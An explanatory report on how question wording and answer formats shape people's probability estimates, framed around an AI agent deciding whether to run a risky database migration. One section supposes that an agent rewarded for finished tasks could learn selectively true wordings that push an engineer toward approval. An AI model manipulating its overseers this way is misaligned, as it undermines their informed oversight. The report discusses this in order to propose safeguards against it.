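When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they answer "yes", so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from other objects mostly doesn't get worse. Demanding more evidence would be right if a miss and a false alarm cost the same, but it is wrong when a miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm $6,000, unless the person allows for those costs. An agent can avoid part of the problem by asking for a probability and applying the threshold itself, as in the field experiment that combined labelers' stated probabilities for rare conditions.

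The prevalence effect looks like the opposite of base-rate neglect, since these searchers respond strongly to how rare the target is. This may be because the searchers experience the base rate one image at a time, while the doctors in the Harvard study read it in a sentence. Like the searchers, an engineer who has watched hundreds of harmless migrations may overlook a warning sign that a newcomer would notice.

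### Experts and feedback

Professional experience does not reliably prevent these errors. Friedman gave one of his surveys to 775 members of the public, who were about as overconfident as the officials. In the forecasting tournaments, people who rated themselves experts on a question were neither clearly more accurate on it nor better calibrated.

Weather forecasters are the usual exception. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that American forecasters' probabilities for rain matched how often it rained. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, also describe racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as well calibrated, and note that all of these groups get quick feedback on their judgments. The groups also judge the same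 kind of event repeatedly and are used to thinking in odds.

Intelligence analysts seldom get prompt feedback, yet some of them forecast well. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored more than 1,500 forecasts made over about six years by a Canadian intelligence unit. They found high discrimination and good calibration, with underconfidence as the main error. Friedman's officials gave intuitive answers in a survey, while these forecasts came from considered reports for which the analysts were accountable. How people arrive at an answer may therefore matter as much as their profession, and an engineer who replies to an agent between two other tasks is answering more as the officials did.

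She also gets less useful feedback than a weather forecaster, even though she learns within minutes whether a migration has worked. If the true risk is 1%, she has a 37% chance of seeing no loss in 100 migrations. Someone who believes the risk is zero can go years without finding out she is wrong.

### What training achieves

Training experiments use two main kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives people the right answer after each judgment. Performance feedback compares their stated probabilities with how often they were right, for example by telling someone that the answers she was 90% sure of were right 70% of the time.

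Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people make 200 judgments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback on their performance after every session. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. People seem to have learned simply to state less extreme numbers, and one round of feedback is enough for that. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that performance feedback reduced overconfidence, while teaching people about the subject improved their discrimination but made them more overconfident.

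Kelly and Mandel provide the clearest evidence that training can simply lower confidence. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. Among other things, the course taught analysts to compare a bet on their own answer with a wheel bet that wins with their stated probability, and to adjust that probability until they had no preference. It also had them imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. The test questions were about city populations. Analysts gave 90% ranges in one task, and in the other they judged statements true or false and stated their confidence.

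Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final figure averages errors in opposite directions. The analysts' ranges had been much too narrow and became better calibrated. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts had been underconfident from the start, and the course made them more so. If the course had taught a general skill of knowing how much they knew, analysts who improved more on one task should also have improved more on the other, but they did not.

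The best results come from the Good Judgment Project, the research team behind the forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015. The team randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online groups, and to receive either about an hour of training or none. The training taught people to start from a base rate, average several opinions, and avoid both overconfidence and excess caution. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three of those years.

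| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people who worked alone, an hour of training halved overconfidence, and the benefit lasted through the year. Roughly two thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from better predictions. Even so, forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time, less often than those made with 95% confidence.

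Chang and colleagues followed the training through all four years and found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 12% each year. When trained forecasters said which principle they had used, those who cited comparison classes (the base rate in similar cases) had the best scores. But forecasters chose when to cite a comparison class, and questions with an obvious one may just be easier.

Several years of forecasting alone did not improve the forecasters' accuracy or calibration, although they kept seeing how questions turned out and could look up their Brier scores on a leaderboard. This fits other evidence that people learn little from outcomes and scores alone. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave one group scores after each trial and told them after each block how over- or underconfident they had been, but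 their calibration did not improve. However, Kelly and Mandel list several studies in which outcome feedback did help, and one in which it turned overconfidence into underconfidence. One difficulty is that a single outcome contains little information about calibration.

If people mostly need to be less certain, it may be enough to tell them so. Friedman showed a random subset of his officials a page explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a graph of the results. They spent an average of two minutes on it and scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Lower certainty accounted for 91% of the improvement. They still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time would have, and the study did not test whether the effect lasted beyond the survey.

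### Learning from a classifier's probabilities

An AI system that attaches a probability to each of its predictions might teach calibration by example. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested this idea with 300 novices who judged images of white blood cells. The novices first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100, but saw an image classifier's prediction after each one instead of the right answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells without help or feedback, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score.

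Three groups of 100 participants saw predictions from the same classifier, and only the display differed. All of them learned that the classifier was about 94% accurate. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it was trained on human probability judgments. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, which kept the classifier's accuracy the same but were much more certain. More than 80% of the cells had a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%. The third group saw only the predicted category.

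To describe over-extremity, Hegeman and colleagues fitted a curve to the participants' answers:

log-odds of the event = *α* × log-odds of the stated probability + *β*

Here log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *β* measures a general tendency to answer too high or too low. An *α* of 1 means that a person is as certain as she should be, and an *α* below 1 means that her answers are too extreme. All three groups started with an *α* between 0.27 and 0.30.

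| Display | Calibration error of the display | Change in people's calibration error | Change in *α* | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.036 | −0.020 | +0.26 | +3.8 points |
| Recalibrated, more certain probabilities | 0.005 | No clear change | About 0 | +3.0 points |
| Category only | Not applicable | No clear change | +0.05 | +2.6 points |

Only the group that saw the cautious display became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured here as the reliability term of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, and its *α* rose from 0.29 to 0.55. If we ignore *β*, a stated 90% corresponded to a true frequency of about 65% before and 77% afterwards, and a stated 2% corresponded to about 24% before and 11% afterwards.

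The other two groups had received feedback in the form of 100 right answers and were working for a bonus under a proper scoring rule, but their calibration did not improve.

The cautious display did not clearly teach people which cells were difficult. Resolution rose by 0.010 in that group, but the difference from the other groups could be due to chance, and accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three. Hegeman and colleagues also corrected each person's answers with a curve fitted to that person, which removes any uniform change in certainty. If people had learned which cells to be more certain about, their corrected answers would have become more spread out, but the spread grew only slightly, and about equally in every group. People had apparently picked up the classifier's general level of certainty and applied it to every cell.

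A well-calibrated model can be a bad example for people who are less accurate than it is. A model that is right 94% of the time must give probabilities close to 0% or 100% to be calibrated, and a perfect one would always give 0% or 100%, which is the same as giving the right answer. Novices were right about 70% of the time. If they copied the recalibrated model's certainty and always answered 6% or 94%, their calibration error would be (0.94 − 0.70)², or about 0.058, which is nearly as high as their initial error. The cautious model's error of 0.036 corresponds to a typical gap of 19 points between its certainty and its accuracy. Its certainty was therefore roughly that of a calibrated model that is right 75% of the time, which happened to be about the right level for novices.

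The same display would presumably make an expert who is right 95% of the time underconfident, but the experiment included no experts. It tested people in a single session of about an hour, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or carries over to other tasks.

A display that teaches people well may not lead to the best joint decisions with the AI. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI overstated its certainty, because they trusted it more. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants became better at predicting when an AI would be right even if its confidence was inverted, so that high confidence meant a likely error. The study did not test whether learning to interpret the AI's confidence also improves people's judgment of their own answers.

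Teaching people to be less certain has limited value for an agent that only needs a usable number. If the agent has a record of someone's past answers, it can make the same adjustment with a formula, without taking up their time. Training is more useful when no such record exists, or when it gets people to look up the base rate, which can add information that no formula could recover from their answers.

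## How does the wording of a risk question change the answer?

The engineer's answer also depends on how the agent words its question. Some wordings change how likely she thinks the loss is, while others change only which action she prefers. An agent that asks for a probability and applies the 6% action threshold itself avoids many of the effects on preference, but anything that changes the probability she states can still change the agent's decision.

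### Gains and losses

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people if nothing were done, and offered both groups the same two options in different words. The first group could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. The second group could accept 400 deaths for certain, or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would, and 78% chose the gamble.

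This framing effect has replicated well. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, puts it at about 0.6 standard deviations, close to the estimates from a replication across many laboratories and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. In a meta-analysis of over 40 studies with similar problems, 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss.

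An agent could give the engineer the same choice in two ways:

- "Waiting will cost us $6,000 for certain. If I run the migration now, there is a 6% chance that we lose $100,000 and a 94% chance that we lose nothing."
- "We have $100,000 at stake. Waiting will save $94,000 of it for certain. If I run the migration now, there is a 94% chance that we save all of it and a 6% chance that we save nothing."

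More people would probably choose to run the migration after reading the version about losses. The difference may be smaller than in the disease problem, because the effect shrinks when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%.

The difference between the two versions partly reflects missing information rather than preference, although both state the probability. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested how much these omissions matter with 1,697 American adults and four scenarios, one of them a financial investment. With the usual wording, 24% gambled when they read about gains and 48% when they read about losses. When the question spelled out both parts of each option, the figures were 25% and 35%. The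 gap fell from about 24 points to about 10, so the omissions explain over half of the effect.

Those complete descriptions still used only one set of terms, such as "saved" and "not saved". In an earlier experiment that Kühberger describes, the certain option mixed terms, with 200 people saved and 400 dead, and the effect disappeared. An agent that needs someone to make a choice instead of estimating a probability should therefore state both what the company would keep and what it would lose.

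### Counts and percentages

Natural frequencies are counts of cases, such as 8 out of 10, that show the size of each group. They help most when someone has to combine a base rate with new evidence. Suppose an automatic check has just warned about the migration. The agent could write: "1% of such migrations lose records. The check warns before 80% of those and before 20% of the others. How likely is a loss?" Or it could write: "Of 1,000 such migrations, 10 lose records, and the check warns before 8 of them. It also warns before 198 of the other 990. How many of the migrations with a warning lose records?"

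The answer is 8 out of 206, or 3.9%, so the agent should run the migration. Many people mistake the 80% for the answer. An engineer who did this would have the company spend $6,000 to avoid an expected loss of $3,900.

In a 1995 study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, people solved 48% of Bayesian reasoning problems when the numbers were given as counts and 22% when they were given as percentages, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. A later meta-analysis found lower success rates but a larger relative gain, from 4% with percentages to 24% with counts. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) points out that training also helps, and that some people solve the problems in either format.

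About three quarters of people still get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong when the numbers are given as counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, asked people to write down their calculations and found that many had converted the counts back into percentages, which lost them the advantage of counts. In an experiment from *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, counts did not significantly help people who had to do a demanding memory task at the same time. An engineer who answers an agent in the middle of other work may be in a similar position.

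An agent that already has all three numbers should do this arithmetic itself. Counts are more useful when the agent needs a number from the engineer, because asking "Out of 1,000 migrations like this one, how many would lose records?" makes her think of a comparison class.

Stating a risk as a count instead of a percentage can also change people's choices when there is nothing to calculate. In 2000 Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% of the clinicians refused. When told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one, 21% refused. The count may have made clinicians picture violent patients.

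### Short and long periods

A small risk looks larger over a longer period. If each migration has a probability *p* of losing records and the migrations are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *n* migrations is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A company that runs 50 migrations a year, each with a 1% risk of losing records, has about a 39% chance of losing records at least once that year. The same engineer should therefore give very different answers to "How likely is this migration to lose records?" and "How likely are we to lose records this year?"

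People can take the same risk more seriously when its probability is given for a longer period. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people the chance of dying on a single car trip, about 1 in 3.5 million, and others the chance over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100. Fewer than 10% of the single-trip group expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% of the lifetime group. In the single-trip group, 54% supported a law requiring protection, compared with 78% in the lifetime group. In 2006 Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher found that people also saw more danger in a flood risk when they read the figure for 30 years instead of one year.

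When people supply the probability themselves, they often barely adjust it for the length of the period. In the forecasting tournaments, ordinary forecasters gave the Syrian government a 40% chance of falling within three months, and others gave it a 41% chance of falling within six. Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six. Their answers were much closer to consistent, since a steady risk of 15% per three months implies 28% over six.

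An engineer who neglects the period in this way might say 5% whether the agent asks about one migration or a whole year. If the agent converts the yearly answer into a risk per migration, it gets 0.1%. The safest period to ask about is the one the decision covers, which here is a single migration.

### Listing the ways it could happen

An engineer may also give a higher probability if the agent lists how records could be lost. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a level of support, the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to *B* is

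*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

If *A* can happen in two ways, *A*₁ and *A*₂, the theory assumes that

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁ or *A*₂) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

The first inequality means that naming the ways an event can happen increases the total support for it, and the second means that judging each way separately increases the total further.

Suppose "we lose customer records" has a support of 2 for the engineer and "we lose nothing" has 38. She will answer 2/40, or 5%. If the agent asks how likely they are to lose records "through a failed backup, a script that stops halfway, overwritten edits or anything else", the support might rise to 3. Her answer would be 3/41, or 7.3%. That is above the action threshold, although she has learned nothing new about the system. Listing several ways for the migration to go well would lower her answer.

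Tversky and Koehler tested the theory by asking Stanford students about causes of death. One group estimated that natural causes account for 58% of deaths, on average. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Doctors showed the same pattern in Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues' *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. Each doctor read about one patient and judged the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to more than ten years of survival. Only one of the four outcomes could happen, but their average probabilities added up to 164%.

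Naming examples in a question doesn't always raise people's probability estimates. In 2004, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing unusual examples could lower the estimates, presumably because people gave too little thought to the more common ones. An agent that mentions only unusual failures might therefore make a migration seem safer.

A higher answer may be more accurate if the engineer had forgotten a real danger, but a total of 164% shows that a list can also inflate probabilities. The agent should probably name the dangers it has evidence for, add "or in any other way", and ask for a single total, because adding up separate answers would probably exaggerate the risk.

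### The options on offer

The number of options matters too. People seem to start from an even split over the options in front of them and then adjust too little for what they know. Craig Fox and his colleagues named this partition dependence. In a model by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003),

stated odds = (*n*_A / *n*_B)^(1 − λ) × (believed odds)^λ,

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of options that describe the event and its opposite. The weight λ runs from 0, for someone who splits her answer evenly, to 1, for someone who ignores the number of options.

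Suppose the engineer's evidence supports a 4% risk, and take λ to be 0.8 for illustration. Her believed odds are 0.04/0.96, and the model gives these answers:

| Options in the question | Total probability she gives to a loss | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Loss; no loss | 7.3% | Wait |
| Loss from a failed backup; from the script; from overwritten edits; no loss | 8.9% | Wait |
| Loss; short outage only; slow queries only; no problem | 5.9% | Run |

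The agent should run the migration at a 4% risk, but only the answer to the last question would lead it to do so. Even the plain two-option question leads people to overstate a rare harm, because they tend to shift their estimates toward an even split, which is 50% for two options.

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed branches that had accounted for another 39%, that share should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics made similar errors.

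Fox and Clemen (2005) found the same drift when people divided a numerical scale into ranges, where there is nothing to forget, so the drift can't come only from forgetting the missing causes, as support theory would suggest, though that may still contribute. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. An engineer who knows her database should therefore have a λ closer to 1 than someone who doesn't, but an agent still shouldn't assume that her estimate for "something else" fully accounts for the causes it didn't list.

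### Words for probabilities

The agent might ask an engineer, "Is data loss unlikely?" Official definitions of "unlikely" differ widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses it for anything from 0% to 33%, American intelligence agencies for 20% to 45%, and British ones for 25% to 35%. An engineer who says yes could mean 1% or 30%, so the agent can't tell whether the risk is above its 6% threshold.

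Readers disagree about what verbal probabilities mean as much as institutions do. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Putting a numerical range beside a term like "unlikely" helps people interpret it as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's probability terms in 24 countries and found that people took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the range to each sentence brought their interpretations closer to the official ones. For the migration, an agent could offer "very unlikely (under 2%)" and "unlikely (2% to 10%)", but the threshold falls within the second range, so an answer of "unlikely" wouldn't show whether the risk is above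 or below it. The words add little if the engineer is willing to give a number.

Wording can also change people's decisions without changing the probability they have in mind. In 1999 Teigen and Brun told people either that there was "some possibility" that a headache treatment would help or that it was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean about 30% to 35%, but about 90% recommended the treatment after the first phrase and about a third after the second. The choice between "there is some possibility of data loss" and "it's quite uncertain that we would lose data" could have a similarly large effect on whether an engineer lets the migration go ahead.

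### Numbers that people see first

If the agent writes, "I estimate a 3% risk of data loss. What is your estimate?", the engineer will probably give a lower number than if the agent had written 20%. This is anchoring, one of the three heuristics in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. In the Many Labs project, 36 groups of participants answered four similar anchoring questions, and every effect was larger than one standard deviation.

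Those anchors carried no information, but an AI's estimate usually does, so people can reasonably move somewhat towards it. But they may move too far. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) includes experiments with useful anchors, such as expert predictions of basketball scores. People were less willing to move a given distance from the anchor when that distance was close to the largest adjustment the question allowed, apparently because the move felt extreme. If an agent shows 3% on a scale that ends at 10%, an engineer who believes the risk is 9% may hesitate to say so.

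### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

People also pick up an AI's level of certainty. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, in three stages of 40 questions. They worked alone in the first and third stages. In the second, they gave an answer and a confidence level for each question, then saw an AI's answer and confidence level. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

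In the second stage, people's average confidence in their own answers moved about 0.4 standard deviations towards the AI's, even though they stated their confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer to it. Some of the shift remained in the third stage, when the AI was gone. It made no clear difference whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched. People who learned after each question whether they had been right shifted less, and in the third stage their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

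The shift toward the AI's confidence made calibration worse for most people. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so the closer their confidence came to the AI's, the further it was from their own accuracy. In the first stage, more accurate people had been slightly more confident, but this relationship disappeared after they worked with the AI. The cautious display in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* improved calibration, presumably because its level of certainty suited novices better.

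Every group in the experiment saw an AI at some point, so practice might explain part of the rise in confidence. Li and colleagues note that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice would not explain. But unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway.

Experiments also link people's confidence to the AI's answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions was 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was highly certain, though the AI may have been more certain about cases that were also easier for people. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles, saw an AI's classification and could then change their answer. Their confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.8 out of 7, and it rose whether or not the AI was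 right. On articles where the AI was completely wrong, their accuracy fell from 26% to 18%.

### Asking first or showing first

These results favor asking the engineer for her estimate before showing her the agent's, so that any agreement is evidence for the agent's estimate. If she says 5% after the agent has told her 5%, the agent can't tell whether she checked the backup or just accepted its number.

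A person's first answer also shows how much she is relying on her own knowledge. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from just 27 people, in which someone had answered first and the AI disagreed. The least confident people adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. But the relationship held after allowing for whether each answer was right, so confident people sometimes resisted the AI without good reason.

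Having people answer alone has a drawback too, because the AI may know more. In Li and colleagues' task, people's first answers were right 64% of the time, while the AI was right 80% of the time. A second answer takes more of the engineer's time, and it may sound more certain than it should. *What's the Difference?* (2026) studied people who diagnosed their own symptoms with an AI's help. When the AI contradicted them, they often switched to its view and were about as confident in it as they had been in their own.

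The agent can avoid much of this problem by sharing its evidence before its estimate. It might tell the engineer that the backup log ends at 2 a.m. and that 3 of the last 400 migrations lost records, then ask for her probability before showing its own. It should record her answers from before and after she sees its estimate. The first answer is probably worth her time when the question is about her own backup, but it may not be when the question depends on public information, where the AI is probably the better forecaster. Over a long series of questions, asking first protects her only partly, since people in Li and colleagues' experiment drifted towards the AI even though they always answered first.

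### When the agent has a stake in the answer

All of these effects let whoever writes the question influence the answer. Here the agent writes it, and the agent's task is to finish the migration. If its developers reward it for completed tasks, it could learn wordings that tend to get a low estimate or a quick yes, without anything like an intention to mislead.

An agent could influence an engineer's choice without saying anything false. In DeKay's experiment, among people who read about gains, 11% gambled when they saw only the good part of the certain option and the bad part of the gamble. When they saw only the bad part of the certain option and the good part of the gamble, 62% did. An agent could similarly write that waiting will cost $6,000 and that running the migration now has a 94% chance of costing nothing. Both statements would be true, but the engineer would not read that the migration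 could also cost $100,000.

Slanted wording can change the engineer's beliefs as well as her choice. Kühberger describes work by Sher and McKenzie, who argue that people choose their words for a reason and that listeners sensibly draw conclusions from those choices. Speakers tend to describe a glass as half full when they expected it to be emptier. If the agent calls the migration "94% safe", the engineer may reasonably conclude that the agent has investigated and found the risk low. That conclusion is wrong if the agent chose the phrase because it gets approvals.

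One remedy is a fixed template that people write in advance, such as "If I [action] now, how likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that [harm]?" The agent fills in only the action and the harm. The template will have some slant, but the slant stays the same from one question to the next, so anyone with enough recorded outcomes can measure it and correct for it. The agent still chooses which harm to name and which facts to attach. To limit the choice of facts, the template would also have to list those the agent must always include, such as the date of the last tested backup.

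Another remedy is to ask different people the question in opposite wordings. When some of Friedman's officials judged a statement and others judged its reverse, their probabilities added up to 110%. Suppose one engineer says there is a 10% chance of losing records, and a colleague says there is a 95% chance of losing none. Their answers add up to 105%. The second answer implies a 5% chance of loss, so the average estimate is 7.5%. The agent also learns that the two estimates fall on opposite sides of its threshold, though it can't tell from one pair whether the wording or the engineers caused the difference. Asking one person both questions in a row would help little, because she would subtract her first answer from 100%.

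Asking two engineers takes twice as much attention, and using opposite wordings doesn't remove the effect of an anchor that appears in both. When only one engineer is available, software outside the agent's control can pick one of the two wordings at random. The slants should then roughly cancel out over many questions, and an engineer who knows the wording was chosen at random has no reason to infer anything from it.

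## Which answer format gives the best-calibrated judgment?

If two people would understand a question differently, no answer format can fix it. Decision analysts test for this by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including future ones, but can't read the asker's mind. The question passes if she could answer it without asking what it means. Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar requirement in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, which is that the question should be about something people could measure with enough time and resources.

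### Defining the event

"Is this migration risky?" fails the test, because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as risky. "If I run the migration now, how likely is it that we permanently lose any customer records?" is better but leaves her with questions. Does a record count as lost if someone restores it from an old backup on Thursday? Do test accounts count? The question also doesn't match the agent's calculation, since losing one record would not cost $100,000. This version passes:

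"If I start the migration by 5 p.m. today, how likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that it destroys at least 1,000 real customers' records that we still can't restore a week later?"

### Five ways to ask

The loss either happens or doesn't, so the engineer can express a belief about it with a single probability. But many risks depend on a quantity, and people can describe their beliefs about a quantity in several ways. Suppose a nightly job starts in 60 minutes and will destroy customer records if the migration is still running. The risk of loss is then the probability that the migration takes more than 60 minutes.

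| Format | What the agent asks |
|---|---|
| Single probability | How likely is the migration to take more than 60 minutes? |
| Range at a set confidence | What range are you 90% sure will contain the migration's length? |
| Rating a set range | How likely is the length to be between 20 and 50 minutes? |
| Four-step question | What is the lowest plausible length? The highest? Your best guess? How confident are you that your range will contain the true length? |
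| Bins | Divide 100% among these lengths: under 20 minutes, 20 to 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80, over 80. |

If people reported their beliefs accurately, all five formats would give consistent answers. In experiments they don't.

### Producing a range and rating one

People are much more overconfident when they produce a range for an unknown figure than when they rate how likely a given range is to contain it. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003), Hansson, Juslin and Winman had 20 students produce ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Another 20 students rated how likely those same ranges were to contain the true figures. The raters were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, significantly less than the first group. When the raters then produced ranges of their own, they were about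 as overconfident as the first group. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), by the same researchers, reports two experiments in which rating ranges almost eliminated overconfidence.

They think people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. Suppose the engineer remembers four migrations, which took 15, 25, 30 and 45 minutes. If the agent asks for a range she is certain of, she may say 15 to 45. If those four are a random sample, the next migration has a 2 in 5 chance of being the shortest or longest of the five, which would put it outside her range. With *n* remembered cases the chance is 2/(*n* + 1), so she would need to remember 19 cases to give a range that holds 90% of the time. If the agent instead asks how likely the migration is to take more than 40 minutes, she can answer one in four, because one of the four did. That answer may also be wrong, but such errors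 cancel out over many questions.

On this account, rating a range helps less when people rate their own, because they judge it using the same remembered cases they used to produce it. In *Judgement Swapping and Aggregation* (Lyon, Fidler and Burgman, 2012), 22 philosophy students and academics gave ranges for 30 quantities, stated their confidence in each range, and then rated their confidence in another participant's ranges. The ranges contained the truth 43% of the time. People were overconfident by 24 percentage points about their own ranges and by 9 about someone else's.

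People can still be overconfident when they rate ranges instead of producing them. Lyon and colleagues cite experiments by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people were overconfident by 44 to 67 points when they produced ranges and by 12 to 39 points when they rated them. A range that the agent makes up can also anchor the person's judgment. The agent can reduce this danger by using a limit from the decision itself, such as the 60 minutes before the nightly job, so that the person gives a single probability.

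### The four-step question

When an agent needs a range from the person, for example because it doesn't know what values are plausible, asking for each end separately helps. The philosopher Mandelkern and a co-author cite a study in which people gave ranges that were meant to contain the truth 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 39% of the time when people gave both ends at once and 57% when they gave each end separately.

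The four-step question asks for the low and high ends of a range separately and lets people choose their own confidence level. Hemming and colleagues used it in a study for the Australian Department of Defence, which wanted to know how many aircraft of a new type it would lose. For each cause of loss, experts gave the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number and their best estimate. They then stated how confident they were, from 50% to 100%, that their range would contain the true number.

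The main evidence for the four-step format is *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), which compared it with a three-step version that fixes the confidence level in advance. In three studies, groups of 21, 24 and 34 experts estimated rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Across the studies, 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. In two of them, the four-step format appeared to reduce overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-step version. The 95% confidence interval was 0.04 to 1.18, so the real advantage could be large or almost nothing.

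Later results still show plenty of overconfidence. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) put four-step questions to 550 members of the public in three experiments. When converted to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time. In the Australian study, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only 36% of the time. Neither study included a three-step group, so the three-step version might have done even worse.

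Mandel and colleagues also tested the common advice to ask for the range before the best guess, so that people don't anchor on the guess. The order made no difference to calibration, and it affected the accuracy of the best guess in only one of nine tests. About a quarter of the answers in the first two experiments were incomplete or contradictory, for example with a best guess outside the range. In the third experiment, on-screen reminders helped reduce this to 11%.

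### Converting answers to the same confidence level

People who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that can't be compared directly. The usual conversion, which Mandel and colleagues used, stretches or shrinks each side of the range around the best guess. Let *L* be the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the confidence level wanted:

new lower end = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

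new upper end = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose the engineer says the migration will take 20 to 50 minutes, with a best guess of 30, and is 60% confident in that range. To convert this to a 90% range, the agent multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60 = 1.5. The lower end becomes 30 − 10 × 1.5 = 15 minutes and the upper end becomes 30 + 20 × 1.5 = 60 minutes.

The formula treats confidence as proportional to the width of the range, which would be correct if she thought all values on each side of her best guess were equally likely up to a fixed limit. Most beliefs tail off gradually, so adding the last few points of confidence requires a much wider range. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve on each side, her 90% range should be about 10 to 69 minutes, and the range from 15 to 60 has only a 79% chance of containing the true length.

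This error could change the agent's decision. If the agent trusts the converted range and splits the remaining 10% evenly between the two ends, it will estimate a 5% risk that the migration takes more than 60 minutes. That is below the 6% action threshold, so it will run the migration. But if the range has only a 79% chance of being right, an even split of the remaining 21% puts the risk at more than 10%, and the agent should wait.

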